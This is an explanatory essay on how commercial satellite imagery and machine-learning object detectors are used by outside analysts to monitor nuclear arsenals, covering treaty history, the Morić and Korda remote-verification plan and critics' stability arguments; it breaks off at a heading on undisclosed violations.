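# Machine learning, commercial satellite imagery and arms control

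## Commercial satellites, outside analysts and arms control

Arms control agreements limit states' weapons, and they work only if each side can check, at least roughly, what the other has. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union did much of that checking with their own secret satellites. Outside analysts (researchers, campaign groups and journalists without access to secret intelligence) now do some of it with commercial satellite imagery, which companies sell to governments, businesses and private customers. Increasingly, they also use machine learning, software that learns from examples to pick out a given kind of object. In 2021, outside analysts found hundreds of unannounced missile silos under construction in China.

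People who study nuclear weapons disagree about whether this is good for relations between states. Part of the disagreement is political, but much of it depends on technical facts: what the images show, how often they arrive, and how much of the searching can be automated.

### What the images show

Most of the images are optical. The sensor records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. According to *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025), the satellite usually takes a sharp black-and-white image and a coarser color one, and software merges the two into a sharp color picture like those in Google Earth. An image from straight overhead shows roofs but no walls, so analysts often rely on shadows for information. At a Chinese reactor site, Krawec recognized the dome of the reactor building from the curve of its shadow.

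Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud, because the satellite sends out its own radio pulses and records the echoes. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) compares the method to walking past a slatted fence in the dark with a flashlight. Each gap shows a sliver of the scene behind, and the brain assembles the slivers into a whole. The satellite likewise combines echoes from many points along its path into one detailed image. If it later repeats the path, a technique called coherent change detection can compare the two sets of echoes and mark where the surface has changed. In Korda's example, an optical image shows only that a road into a military facility exists, but the radar comparison shows that something, perhaps heavy vehicles, disturbed the road between the two dates.

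Thermal imagery records heat from the ground and buildings, which can reveal whether a plant is running. The British company SatVu put its HotSat-2 satellite, which has a resolution of 3.5 m, into commercial service in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the company imaged activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude.

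Resolution here means the width of ground that one pixel covers. A six-meter truck is two pixels long at 3 m, a dozen at 50 cm and twenty at 30 cm. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* sets out a scale from 0 to 9 for what an analyst can make out in an image. The scale uses ground resolved distance, the smallest gap at which two objects still look separate, which is larger than the pixel width. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, places 30 cm pixels at about level 6, or 40 to 75 cm of ground resolved distance. The levels that follow assume the same ratio for coarser images, which is only an approximation.

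| Pixel width | Approximate level | What a trained analyst can recognize in an optical image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 | A large air-defense missile site, from its roads and layout; large hangars |
| 50 cm | 5 | A mobile missile launcher as distinct from its support vans, at a known base and without camouflage |
| 30 cm | 6 | A sedan as distinct from a station wagon; the model of a helicopter; the spare tire on a truck |

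Detecting an open silo door falls at level 4, between the first two rows. The middle row's rating for telling a launcher from a van assumes that the analyst already knows the base and that no net covers the vehicle. Finding a launcher somewhere in a forest is a different problem. For thermal imagery, the scale requires finer resolution than today's commercial sensors offer. Picking out warm missile support vans in their garrison takes a ground resolved distance of 1.2 to 2.5 m, which is finer than HotSat-2 provides.

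The sharpest optical images now on general sale are in the 30 cm class. The six newest satellites of the American company Vantor, formerly Maxar, reach 34 cm when pointed straight down, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. The Finnish company ICEYE (2026) sells radar images at a finer resolution, up to 16 cm. *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* (Jewett, 2026) reports the company's plans for a successor satellite.

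Revisit time is the gap between two usable images of the same place. Vantor (2026) reports up to 15 passes a day over one location. It plans to launch satellites with 40 cm resolution from 2027, after which the gap could fall to 15 minutes. A pass over cloud yields no usable optical image, so the gap can be much longer in practice. Moric (2022), a researcher at Princeton University, calculated average gaps over the northern hemisphere for all commercial operators together. At a resolution of 5 m, they were under six hours for optical imagery and under two hours for radar.

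Commercial satellites can image one place often without covering every place. Korda writes that some fleets can now image the entire globe at 50 cm every day, but this is hard to reconcile with the capacity that companies advertise. Vantor claims more capacity than any other commercial provider, and its ten satellites collect an area about the size of Australia each day, roughly a twentieth of the world's land. The American company Planet does cover nearly everything daily with its shoebox-sized satellites, but at 3 to 4 m. An analyst who knows where to look can order sharp images several times a day, so long as no company or government withholds them. One who does not know must start with coarse images and use them to decide where a sharp one is worth buying, a method Krawec calls tipping and cueing.

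### How satellites made arms control possible

In the 1950s the United States knew little about Soviet forces and planned for the worst. According to an account that Moric quotes, the Soviet air force set off an American panic over a "bomber gap" by flying the same aircraft past twice at an air show. The CORONA satellites, which returned their first photographs in 1960, ended such scares. Their resolution improved from about 12 m to 1.5 m by the time the program closed in 1972. By June 1964 they had photographed all 25 of the Soviet Union's complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and in 1968 an intelligence report could state flatly that no new complex had appeared in the past year. Verifying a treaty that caps launchers requires this kind of negative finding. Moric attributes the decision to negotiate to politics rather than to the satellites, which made checking possible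 once both governments wanted limits.

The United States and the Soviet Union provided for satellite verification in the agreements they signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Under Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against missiles, each side would check compliance by "national technical means of verification", meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with those of the other, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. Article V of the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers, used the same wording. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, in the Los Angeles Times, recounts that the SALT II treaty of 1979 had similar rules. So did later treaties up to New START, which expired in February 2026.

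The negotiators left the central term undefined on purpose. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues explain in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* that the vagueness gave both sides latitude over methods, though everyone understood that satellite imagery was a major part of them. The ban on concealment also had a gap. It required no change in existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

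Mobile missiles were a problem from the start. The United States wanted the Interim Agreement to ban land-mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify. When the Soviet Union refused, the United States withdrew the proposal and declared that it would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

On-site inspection began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. Inspectors could make checks that satellites could not. In the opening round they recorded 7,681 items on the treaty's lists, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the two sides verified the standard length, diameter, height and weight of the missiles. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country. They could not go wherever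 they liked, so satellites watched the rest of each country. An American inspector told a meeting at the National Academies that the treaty limited inspections to 133 listed activities and was in no sense an "anyplace, anytime" regime.

The treaty also made satellite monitoring easier. For its first three years, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for longer-range road-mobile missiles. According to another chapter from the Federation of American Scientists, the host then had six hours to slide back the roofs and bring out missiles and launchers, which it left in plain view for up to six hours. Each side could make six such requests a year. Such arrangements, in which a state deliberately shows its weapons to another's satellites, are called cooperative technical means.

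Ulrich and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which is collecting evidence, from verification, which is the political judgment about whether a state has complied and how much any breach matters.

### How the work moved outside government

The first satellite images open to the public came from Landsat, a civilian American program that began in 1972. Its resolution of 80 m was enough to map a city but far too coarse to count missiles. Still, in 1986 Johnny Skorve and Tomas Ries of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs used Landsat images to identify Soviet missile installations and bases in a study centered on the Kola peninsula. Asia Times suggests that the public had not known about much of what they found. The French satellite SPOT-1, launched the same year, improved commercial resolution to 10 m, and its pictures of the Chernobyl reactor after the accident showed a wide audience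 what such a satellite could do.

In the 1990s Vipin Gupta, then a doctoral student at the University of London, used satellite images to locate underground nuclear explosions at China's Lop Nor test site. He and Frank Pabian later searched commercial images of the Rajasthan desert for signs that India was preparing a nuclear test, as American officials suspected. Most researchers still needed a cue from another source before an image was of much use.

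Pabian notes that specialists in 1990 foresaw much of what followed, including the mistakes that untrained analysts would make. They did not expect commercial images ever to become sharper than one meter, or free. In early 2000, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite with a resolution better than two meters. By 2015, nearly thirty had a resolution of two meters or better, the best of them 31 cm, and anyone could browse the images for free on Google Earth.

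The groups that now do this work are small. At the Federation of American Scientists, Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda estimate the size of the world's nuclear arsenals from images, budget documents and official disclosures. In 2010 Kristensen and a colleague, Robert Norris, estimated the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads just before the government released the true figure, 5,113. The James Martin Center at the Middlebury Institute in California follows missile programs, especially North Korea's. Open Nuclear Network, based in Vienna, publishes analysis meant to lower the risk of nuclear war, and newspapers such as the *New York Times* have their own visual investigation teams. Korda says that most people in the field are self-taught and that sharp images can cost more than an individual researcher can afford. Analysts are also short of time, and software can help with that.

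### What a detector does

A detector is a machine-learning model that marks the places in an image likely to contain a given target, such as a missile silo. To build one for silos, developers collect images in which people have drawn boxes around known silos, along with many images that contain none. The model gives each patch of an image a score. The scores are useless at first, but a training program compares them with the right answers and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The model learns from these examples, without a written description of a silo. The developers then test the detector on images not used in training, ideally from other regions, because a model trained only on silos in the Chinese desert may have learned to recognize the desert instead of the silos.

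Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. If a region holds 100 silos and the detector marks 90 of them, recall is 90 percent. Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are real targets. If it marks 120 places and 90 are silos, precision is 75 percent, and the other 30 marks are false alarms. Builders can trade one for the other by changing the minimum score at which the detector marks a place.

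Rare targets make high precision very difficult. If an analyst divides a large region into a million patches, of which 100 contain a silo, a detector that wrongly marks one empty patch in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it finds 90 of the 100 silos, about eleven of every twelve marks will be wrong, and a person has to check them all. This is the usual situation in broad area search, which means looking for a rare target across thousands of square kilometers. An accuracy figure alone is therefore of little help. Defence Industry Europe's *ICEYE launches Gen4 satellite with 16 cm SAR imagery* reports that ICEYE advertises software that identifies vessels, aircraft and vehicles with more than 90 percent accuracy. In the silo example, a detector that never marked anything would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

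### Two kinds of stability

How better detection affects the risk of war depends largely on retaliatory forces, the nuclear weapons that a state expects to survive a first strike and be available for use in reply. States protect these weapons by putting them in hardened silos, in submarines or on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile.

Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Two states have it if their missile submarines are impossible to find, because the victim of a surprise attack could still retaliate. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels driven to build more weapons. The ABM Treaty sought this by limiting interceptors, because a state facing few interceptors needs fewer missiles to get past them. Satellite images can strengthen arms-race stability while weakening crisis stability. Images showing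 that a rival's arsenal is modest remove a reason to build more weapons, but they may also show an attacker where to aim.

Supporters of public monitoring say it helps arms control by replacing worst-case guesses with shared evidence and making cheating harder to hide. Critics say it makes states less secure by exposing the forces they rely on for retaliation and putting leaders under public pressure in a crisis. Others think both sides exaggerate its effects, because governments still have better information and decide which findings matter.

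## The view that public monitoring supports arms control

The idea that citizens should help police arms agreements is older than satellites. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed it in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), which reports on a workshop at Princeton University. The idea then lost support because of Cold War fears of spying, and governments built secret aircraft and satellites to do the monitoring themselves. Joseph Rotblat revived it in 1992 and called it "societal verification". He had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and helped found the Pugwash movement of scientists who work for disarmament.

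Rotblat worried that states might lie about what they had. A state that promises to disarm declares its weapons and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration. Iraq had just shown how much a declaration could leave out. It had run secret nuclear work for years, mostly outside the places and procedures that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely covered. Rotblat doubted that better instruments or more satellites would ever be enough. He wanted a treaty to give citizens the right and the duty to report violations by their own government, and to protect those who did. Insiders at laboratories and factories might notice odd recruitment, purchases or research, and people living nearby might notice construction, convoys or pollution.

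No disarmament treaty has adopted this. Negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the only nuclear disarmament treaty so far, received a proposal for a "Rotblat clause" but did not agree to it.

Unlike Rotblat's citizens, most of today's outside analysts live in the United States or Western Europe and study other countries' governments. The workshop report criticizes this as a "selective gaze". Analysts buy images of countries that Washington already distrusts, and what they publish prompts calls for an investigation. That raises more questions, analysts buy more images, and secrecy itself starts to look like guilt. The criticism is only partly fair to the Federation of American Scientists, which counts American warheads as well as Russian and Chinese ones. But Rotblat was relying on people who could see inside their own country's program. Satellites do not replace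 them, because an image of a bunker does not show its contents, which an engineer may know.

### Evidence that anyone can check

The modern argument is about how to prove a violation. Governments with spy satellites usually have better images than anyone else, but publishing them can reveal what the satellites can do. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian missile launch. Outside analysts used its angle and shadows to work out which American satellite had probably taken it, and the picture showed that this type of satellite could achieve a resolution of about 10 cm. The episode, recounted in *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), helps to explain why a government that detects a violation will often withhold the evidence and ask others to take its word.

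Before the 2003 Iraq war, the American and British governments made allegations about Iraqi weapons that proved unfounded. The Princeton workshop report lists the resulting distrust among the reasons independent analysts took up public monitoring.

A commercial image avoids both problems. Publishing it reveals nothing about secret sensors, and a skeptic can buy the same picture or order a new one. Morić and Korda think this would give states another reason to join an agreement, because they could accuse a violator in public and show the evidence. They also think that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly and that a refusal to explain is a better sign of cheating. Commercial imagery would help an honest state answer suspicions quickly, by opening a door or bringing out a vehicle as a satellite passed.

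Supporters also expect shared evidence to curb worst-case planning. Morić and Korda argue that the United States has the most to gain from openness, because it publishes far more about its arsenal than Russia or China do about theirs.

### Limits and data before satellites

Morić and Korda published their plan in November 2025, three months before New START was due to expire. The United States and Russia signed that treaty in 2010. It allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. A missile launcher counted as deployed if it held a missile. Each side sent the other figures for its forces twice a year and reported changes in between. Each could also inspect the other's forces 18 times a year. Up to ten of these inspections were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors picked a missile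 and counted its reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

By 2025 little of this was still working. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), Russia had refused to allow inspections since 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data. The United States stopped sending its own data in March and its notifications in June. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits.

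Morić and Korda start from the judgment that Russia will not readmit inspectors soon. The first step of their plan therefore asks only for things the two sides had already accepted. They would:

- reaffirm New START's limits on launchers and warheads;
- resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of deployed weapons;
- notify each other again when they produced or eliminated a weapon;
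- refrain from interfering with each other's satellites.

They would also set up a commission to settle disputes, as New START did. The arrangement could be a treaty or an informal understanding. An informal understanding would not need ratification, and China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan might find it easier to join.

The data exchange matters because an image of nine launchers at a base is hard to interpret until the owner has declared how many it keeps there. If the owner has declared nine, an image showing a tenth conflicts with the declaration.

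### Showing launchers to satellites

The second step consists of cooperative technical means, of which the sliding roofs of the INF Treaty were an early example.

Silos are the easiest to count because they are hard to build in secret. A silo for the American Minuteman missile is about 24 m deep and nearly 8 m across, so digging one produces roughly 1,100 cubic meters of earth. Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers come out of a small number of known assembly buildings, which satellites can monitor.

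It is harder to tell whether a silo contains a missile. Under the plan, the inspecting side would choose a silo and a time window, and the host would open the door for a passing satellite. The host would open the hatches of submarines in port in the same way. The agreement would limit the number of requests each year, and the host could cover any equipment outside the agreement's scope.

Morić and Korda acknowledge that commercial images may not be sharp enough for this. In a 30 cm image of a submarine with its hatches open, they could see five bumps that might have been missile canisters or protective seals. They think images at about 10 cm could settle such questions in good conditions, especially if the host helped by painting the missile's cover a distinctive color, lighting the silo or putting radar reflectors in empty ones. In 2021, American regulators licensed a company called Albedo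 to sell 10 cm images, but optical images that sharp are not yet on general sale. For now, this check would probably depend on spy satellites. A government that caught a violation with one would again have a picture it did not want to publish, which weakens the case for public evidence more than the case for remote inspection.

Satellites might also detect a missile being loaded into a silo. Morić and Korda cite a 2000 report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which estimated that loading an SS-18, a Russian ICBM, took about 12 hours. They presume that other ICBMs take about as long. Loading requires cranes, transporters and guards. They put the resolution needed to detect an open silo door at 1.2 to 2.5 m, and the resolution needed to detect the vehicles and equipment around it at 2.5 to 4.5 m.

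Those figures are ground resolved distances. If Pabian's ratio for 30 cm images holds here, the pixels would need to be about 1 m wide to show the door and 2 m wide to show the vehicles. Planet's daily images would then be too coarse, and someone would have to order sharper ones of each silo field.

The images must also be taken less than 12 hours apart, or a state that knows the satellites' orbits could load a missile between passes. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone, whether optical or radar, produced sharp enough images often enough. But a winter night lasts longer than 12 hours, so an optical satellite could miss the whole operation, leaving only radar to detect it. A cheater might also pass off loading as maintenance. Morić and Korda reply that abnormally frequent maintenance would arouse suspicion. That would help reveal a large violation, but not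 the loading of one or two missiles.

The plan for bombers would use radar satellites to watch the air bases in all weather, and detection software to count the bombers in the images and sort them by type. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a high-resolution optical satellite to the base to read a code painted on each aircraft's wings or fuselage. A shared database would link the code to the bomber's type, home base and history. Detection errors matter less here than in a broad area search, because the bases are known and the host has declared what should be on them.

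The painted codes would help analysts make distinctions they could not otherwise make from images. A nuclear-capable B-52 differs outwardly from a conventional one by a fin about 30 cm long on each side of the fuselage, which is the length of a single pixel in the best commercial images. A state could paint a false code, but if it gave two bombers the same code, it would have to keep them from ever appearing at two bases at once.

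Mobile launchers would carry similar codes, or a simpler mark identifying their base. Crews would display the codes or marks on base at agreed times or in answer to a surprise request, and could cover or remove the base marks before going on patrol. This reduces, but does not eliminate, the danger that monitoring will help an enemy find a state's retaliatory force. Inspections under New START were also imperfect. The host had an hour after an inspection was announced before it had to lock down the base, and American inspectors observed that this was often long enough for Russia to move its mobile launchers out.

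### Counting warheads

Warheads are the hardest part of the plan, because a state can add them to missiles it already has. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could double the number on its land-based missiles, from 400 to 800, and could realistically add another 400 to 500 on its submarines. It estimates that Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea, and that most of the two countries' additions would require no new launchers.

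One option is to count a fixed number of warheads for each type of launcher. New START counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it carried, and a new agreement could assign a number to each type of missile too. A limit on warheads would then become a limit on launchers, which satellites can check. The drawback is that the count would no longer reflect the actual number of warheads. If the rule assigns three warheads to a missile that carries one, its owner can add two more without breaking the agreement.

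The other option is to count reentry vehicles by satellite. The inspecting side would choose a missile and a time, and the host would remove the missile's cover and leave the reentry vehicles exposed while a satellite passed over. The host would learn which missile had been selected only when it was too late to change what was on it. Morić and Korda argue that this would reveal little of value, since the American government has published much clearer photographs of reentry vehicles. A satellite pass also disturbs a base less than an on-site inspection does, so the two sides could agree to more checks each year than New START allowed.

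The images may not be sharp enough. A table from a 1996 US government brief, which Morić and Korda reprint, gives 3 cm as the resolution for describing nuclear weapon components in enough detail to count and measure them. That is finer than the resolution of the photograph Trump posted. A coarser image may be enough to tell a few exposed cones apart, but Morić and Korda illustrate the idea with photographs taken on the ground rather than from orbit.

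Morić and Korda concede that even a perfect image could not distinguish a warhead from a decoy. New START's inspectors could at least use radiation detectors on objects the host had declared non-nuclear. The reply is that counting the cones still gives an upper limit on warheads, and a state gains little by passing off a decoy as a warhead. This works for the missiles that the other side asks to see but gives no direct information about the rest.

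Warheads in storage are even harder to monitor, and New START did not let inspectors into storage sites. Russia has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 nonstrategic weapons, which are made for shorter-range delivery systems, and the United States has about 200. This part of Morić and Korda's plan does need inspectors, who would first visit sites that the host country had declared empty. Satellites would then monitor the sites for new construction or large deliveries.

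At sites that do hold warheads, the host would halt undeclared traffic by large vehicles, and radar satellites would monitor the ground for disturbance. Compacted sand on the roads and metal chains laid across them would make tracks easier to detect. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would force the host to bring in heavy equipment before removing anything. Morić and Korda accept that satellites would still miss some deceptions, particularly those involving only a few weapons.

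How much this matters depends on the purpose of verification. Morić and Korda think it should reveal a buildup large enough to give one side a strategic advantage or threaten the other's ability to retaliate, and a few hidden warheads would do neither. They point out that New START's 18 inspections a year were a political choice about how much checking was enough. They write that their own system could provide the same transparency as New START, but elsewhere that it would initially be less likely to detect violations. The second claim fits their evidence better.

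### Two precedents

The first precedent is SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both sides nevertheless observed its provisions until 1986, which is good evidence that limits can last for years without on-site inspections or legal force. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the plan. SALT II mainly capped missile launchers and bombers, which are the easiest things to see. The two governments also checked compliance with intercepted signals and human sources as well as satellites, and the public saw little of what they collected.

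In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the U.S. State Department reported "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits during 2024. Morić and Korda take this as proof that remote monitoring could detect significant violations even without cooperation, particularly violations of the limits on missiles and bombers.

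The same State Department report contains the best evidence against relying on satellites alone. The department could not certify that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. Russia was close to the limit when it last sent data, and may have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024. According to the report, declarations and inspections supplied information that national technical means could not provide alone, though even declarations and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty.

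The Federation of American Scientists sees this more favorably, as an example of how capable national technical means can be, since they were the basis for suspecting a breach at all. But the State Department's public reasons were Russia's last declared total and its refusal to provide anything since, which is closer to admitting uncertainty than to reporting a detection. Any further evidence is in a classified annex, so the episode is also little help in judging what commercial images could have established.

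### What has replaced New START

Nothing has replaced New START, which expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one more year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had sent no formal reply by the time the treaty expired. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. American and Russian representatives had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. Russia's presidential spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

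On February 11 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States has made no matching promise. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, denied that there was even a "gentlemen's agreement", according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

Relations had not improved much by the autumn. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives. Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace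 declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the next day that the summit might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations, with or without China.

No government is known to have taken up the Morić and Korda plan. Morić and Korda designed it to get around Russia's objection to inspectors, but that objection does not seem to be the main obstacle now. Putin's offer involved no inspectors, and Washington still did not accept it. Liang reports that American officials want an agreement that covers Russia's nonstrategic weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia's nonstrategic weapons are mostly in storage, where satellites are least useful, and China has refused to join disarmament negotiations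 at this stage. Russia wants a broader change in American policy before it will talk.

Some of the plan's methods need no agreement. Governments and outside analysts can already watch for new silos and count bombers at known bases. But they cannot make either side open a silo or uncover a missile, and the quickest addition either side could make is to put more warheads on the missiles and bombers it already has. Lavrov's promise depends on the United States staying within the limits, but the two governments no longer exchange the warhead figures that would help show whether it has.

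## The view that public monitoring makes states less secure

Critics can accept that satellite images help states check an agreement, but they worry about what else the images reveal and who sees them. Their case draws on research about how nuclear forces survive an attack, why arms control is rare, and why governments keep violations secret. Because all of that research is about governments, each argument needs an extra step before it applies to outside analysts, and that step is often the weakest part of the argument.

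### Forces that can be found

Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College set out the argument from vulnerability in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), explains why such an attack used to look hopeless. Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, and missile defenses let some through. The weapons are also so destructive that an attacker who misses even a few may lose several cities.

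Lieber and Press think the usual protections for nuclear arsenals (hardening, hiding and large numbers) are all weakening. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent in 2017. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, so states depend more on hiding their weapons, and better sensors are making that harder. In the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and passes what they collect to commanders much faster.

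The argument that this makes war more likely has four premises:

1. A state can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one.
2. Better sensors make those weapons easier to find.
3. The state's leaders know this, or suspect it.
4. What they do to protect the weapons looks threatening to the other side.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise. A state that fears for its mobile launchers can send them out of their bases, put them on higher alert or build more. It can also plan to fire as soon as it detects an incoming attack, which leaves little time to discover a false alarm. Moric adds that such a state might jam, dazzle or destroy the satellites, which a rival could take as preparation for a first strike. Lieber and Press had already argued, in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), that preventing nuclear use during a conventional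 war would be much harder than most analysts believed. A state that is losing such a war and expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them before that happens.

The main threat is to crisis stability, but arms-race stability also suffers, and Press thinks arms control could make matters worse. When only nuclear weapons could destroy a silo, equal cuts removed attacking warheads along with targets. An attacker needed several warheads for each silo, so both sides could end up safer. Accurate conventional weapons are now becoming able to destroy some silos, so a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons reduces the number of targets but leaves many of the weapons that threaten them.

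How worrying this is depends on how much retaliation it takes to deter an attack. Optimists think a small chance of losing a couple of cities is enough. Pessimists want retaliation to be certain, because deterrence has to work even against a desperate enemy. Press points out that nuclear-armed states have nearly all planned like pessimists, and that China, for years the exception, has begun to do the same. The argument depends on what leaders fear, so the way these states plan supports it even if the optimists are right.

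The argument is harder to extend to outside analysts. Lieber and Press write about the American military, which can combine satellite images with intercepted signals and drones that circle outside a rival's airspace. Their most detailed demonstration is a study of how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. Even for that military, the results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China. Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88* that they concede this in a footnote.

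Outside analysts could contribute to the early stages of a hunt for mobile launchers. Press describes the American method as starting with peacetime observation of an adversary's patrol areas, preferred routes and timing. Archives of commercial images contain some of this information, and a detector could search years of them for signs of launchers. In a crisis, machine learning mainly adds speed. A launcher's position is useful to an attacker only until the launcher moves, so an image read within minutes is more useful than one read the next morning, though satellites must also pass often enough to supply the images.

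Publication, unlike spying, may also help the state being watched by alerting it that its forces have been found. During parts of the Cold War the United States was trailing every deployed Soviet missile submarine, and the Soviet Union often did not know how well its submarines were evading detection. A state that sees a published image of its hidden launcher at least learns that the hiding place has failed and can find a better one, but it also has a new reason to be afraid, which is the third premise.

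### Monitoring that reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states rarely agree to limit weapons, even though such agreements would save both sides a great deal of money and inspections could make cheating visible. They argue that an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns things that would help in attacking it. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) without giving the monitoring state such an advantage that it would rather attack, or start an arms race, than keep the deal (the security requirement).

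This view comes from a model of bargaining between one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In a simplified version with invented numbers, keeping the deal is worth 100 points, which the two states can divide however they like. If the arming state cheats, it gets 90 points if undetected and 20 if caught. The monitoring state can break the deal by attacking, and it does better the more it has learned about the other state.

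| Chance of detecting cheating | Value of cheating to the arming state | Value of attacking to the monitoring state | Sum | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83 | 30 | 113 | No |
| 50% | 55 | 35 | 90 | Yes |
| 80% | 34 | 75 | 109 | No |

A deal can divide at most 100 points between the two states, and it must give each state at least as much as it could get by breaking the deal. The arming state gets 90 points if it cheats undetected and 20 if it is caught. With a 10 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 83 points on average, so the arming state will not accept less. That leaves at most 17 for the monitoring state, which could get 30 by attacking. With a 50 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth only 55 points, so a split of 60 for the arming state and 40 for the monitoring state satisfies both.

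At 80 percent, the monitoring state knows enough to attack successfully, so it would need 75 points to hold back. That would leave the arming state with 25, less than the 34 it could expect from cheating. If monitoring had revealed nothing of military use, the value of attacking would have stayed at 35 or less, and a deal would have been easier to reach than before. Coe and Vaynman prove more generally that, without the trade-off, some level of monitoring always makes a deal possible. Their own model is a repeated game in which the arming state can also shut out the monitors and build openly.

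Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended, yet it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programs also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate one without learning about the other. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq is a serious counterexample to Morić and Korda's view that a refusal to explain points to cheating.

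Monitoring can reveal a state's military weakness as well as its targets. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have shown how weak it was. The head of the navy ministry spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government worried that the French would stop believing Britain's promise to defend France.

This trade-off mainly threatens arms-race stability, because states that cannot agree on monitoring keep building weapons. But Coe and Vaynman apply it to monitoring that a state has agreed to. On satellites, they are closer to the supporters of public monitoring. They argue that talks on a weapons freeze failed in 1964, but that the SALT I talks, which produced the 1972 agreements, succeeded because satellites had by then become good enough to check compliance without inspectors. This improvement corresponds to moving from the first row to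 the second in the example.

A critic of public monitoring has to claim that satellites and detectors are now pushing states into the third row. If so, an exposed state is worse off than Iraq was, because it can turn away inspectors but not satellites, and refusing to sign an agreement would not help. Machine learning makes the claim more plausible because it allows monitoring on a much larger scale. Inspectors see the sites named in a treaty, but someone who has built a detector to count launchers at declared bases can also run it on images of the rest of the country. The combined results might show how a whole force operates, even if each fact reveals little by itself.

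### Violations that governments keep quiet

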